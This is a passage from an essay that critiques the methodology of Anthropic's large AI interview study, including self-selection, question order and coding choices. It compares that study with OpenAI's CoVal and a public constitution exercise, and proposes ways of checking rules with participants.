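Anthropic's chatbot interviews left far more room for unexpected answers. Anthropic (2025) first tested its interviewer on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworker platforms, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The company then invited its own users, and in one week of December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries completed interviews in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The company claims this is the largest qualitative study ever. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls that claim plausible and dates the results to March 2026.

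These studies asked about people's hopes, worries and experiences rather than about particular rules. They were large enough to study small groups in detail. About 14% of users hoped mainly for personal transformation, and about 5% of those, roughly 550 people, wanted a romantic connection with AI. A sample of 500 would contain three or four such people. Sub-Saharan Africa supplied only about 2,000 of the interviews, but a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.2 points.

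The sample was far from random. Participants already had an account with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, saw the invitation and chose to spend 10 to 15 minutes taking part. Anthropic reports that 67% viewed AI positively and acknowledges that active users have already found it valuable. A random sample of 80,508 people would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But if only half of all users viewed AI positively, and they were twice as likely as the others to accept the invitation, the study would also report 67%. A larger sample would still exclude people who avoid chatbots.

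Self-selection also makes regional comparisons difficult. Users in Africa and South America were more positive about AI than those in Europe and North America, but Anthropic suggests that its users in lower-income countries may be enthusiastic early adopters. The gap may partly reflect who uses Claude in each region, as well as regional differences in how people answer questions.

### Hopes before worries

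The interviewer first asked users to imagine a magic wand and say what AI would do for them. Only 1% of users failed to describe something. The question assumes that AI should do something for the user, so people who want less AI in their lives have no natural answer. The interviewer later asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to "your vision or what you value".

Anthropic found that hopes and worries often went together. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. The company accepts that the question order could encourage this, but argues that it cannot be the whole explanation because the link was much weaker for some subjects than for others. This is reasonable, but a question about what might threaten a person's hopes could easily affect answers on some subjects more than others. Asking a random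 half of users about their worries first would have measured the effect of the order.

Follow-up questions changed the answers too. Many people first mentioned productivity, then time with their families when the interviewer asked what they hoped productivity would bring. The second answer may be closer to what they care about, but it also depends on the interviewer's assumption that a deeper hope lies beneath the first answer. The moral graph trial made the same assumption.

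A version of Claude then sorted the interviews into categories, and the choice of categories affected the results more than random sampling error did. In the list of concerns, 27% of users worried that AI is unreliable, but a separate analysis that searched the whole interview for the same problem found 37%. That gap is about thirty times the textbook margin of error for a sample of this size.

In the earlier test, Anthropic's instructions to the interviewer included hypotheses about each group of professionals. An interviewer given such hypotheses may ask more about what the researchers expect to find, and readers could not tell this from a published percentage. Almost 98% of the professionals said they were satisfied with the conversation, but this does not show whether the interviewer led them toward particular answers.

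That test did include a rare comparison with behaviour. Among the professionals, 65% said they mainly used AI to work alongside them rather than to do tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of real conversations with Claude, people worked alongside the AI on only 47% of tasks. The two figures cover different people and measure different things, so the gap does not prove that anyone misdescribed their habits. But it is a reason to check stated preferences against choices, for example by testing whether people who ask for blunt answers also rate blunt answers higher.

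### What the companies released and changed

| | Public constitution | OpenAI's study and CoVal | Anthropic's interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 21 seeds and the moderation rules | Prompts, replies and six criteria per prompt | Main questions and their order |
| Published data | Statements, votes and code | Rankings, criteria and ratings | 1,250 test transcripts; figures and selected quotations from the user study |
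| Stated use | Training a test model | Changes to the Model Spec | Informing research and how Anthropic builds Claude |
| Follow-up with participants | None reported | New rankings, but no vote on the rules | None reported |

Open data is the most useful remedy that all three exercises tried, because it lets outsiders test the organisers' choices. With the votes from the public constitution, anyone can move the cut-off or restore the duplicates and see which principles change. With CoVal-full, researchers can replace the fourth root in the scoring formula or look for objections that the core version dropped. They can also check the released transcripts from the interviewer's test for leading questions, but the quotations published from the later study are not enough for such a check. Nobody can use open data to recover the views of people whom a screening question turned away.

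The path from public input to company policy is clearest at OpenAI, which adopted some proposals, deferred some, and set others aside on principle or because they were impractical. OpenAI says its reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to judge, such as mass manipulation through political content. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority. These reasons may be sound, but the company still decided which public preferences counted. Anthropic says that its interviews help to shape Claude and that it shares what it learns with policymakers, but these statements are too broad for a participant to trace an answer to a change in the model.

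### Asking people to confirm the rule

OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted their views. It says that finding out would require asking people directly about each change and its effects. This appears practical, since 685 people returned for the CoVal check. Asking a random 300 of them about a proposed rule would give an estimate of the returning group's view with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

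Asking people only to approve a rule would not be enough, since Barari and colleagues found that people readily confirm inaccurate paraphrases of their own answers. OpenAI could instead show people two versions of a rule and the replies each would produce, without saying which version it prefers. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest giving participants examples of model behaviour so that they can connect abstract principles to results. Someone who had voted against scary chatbots would then see, before the rule took effect, that it would make the chatbot refuse to write a ghost story, and could ask for an exception.
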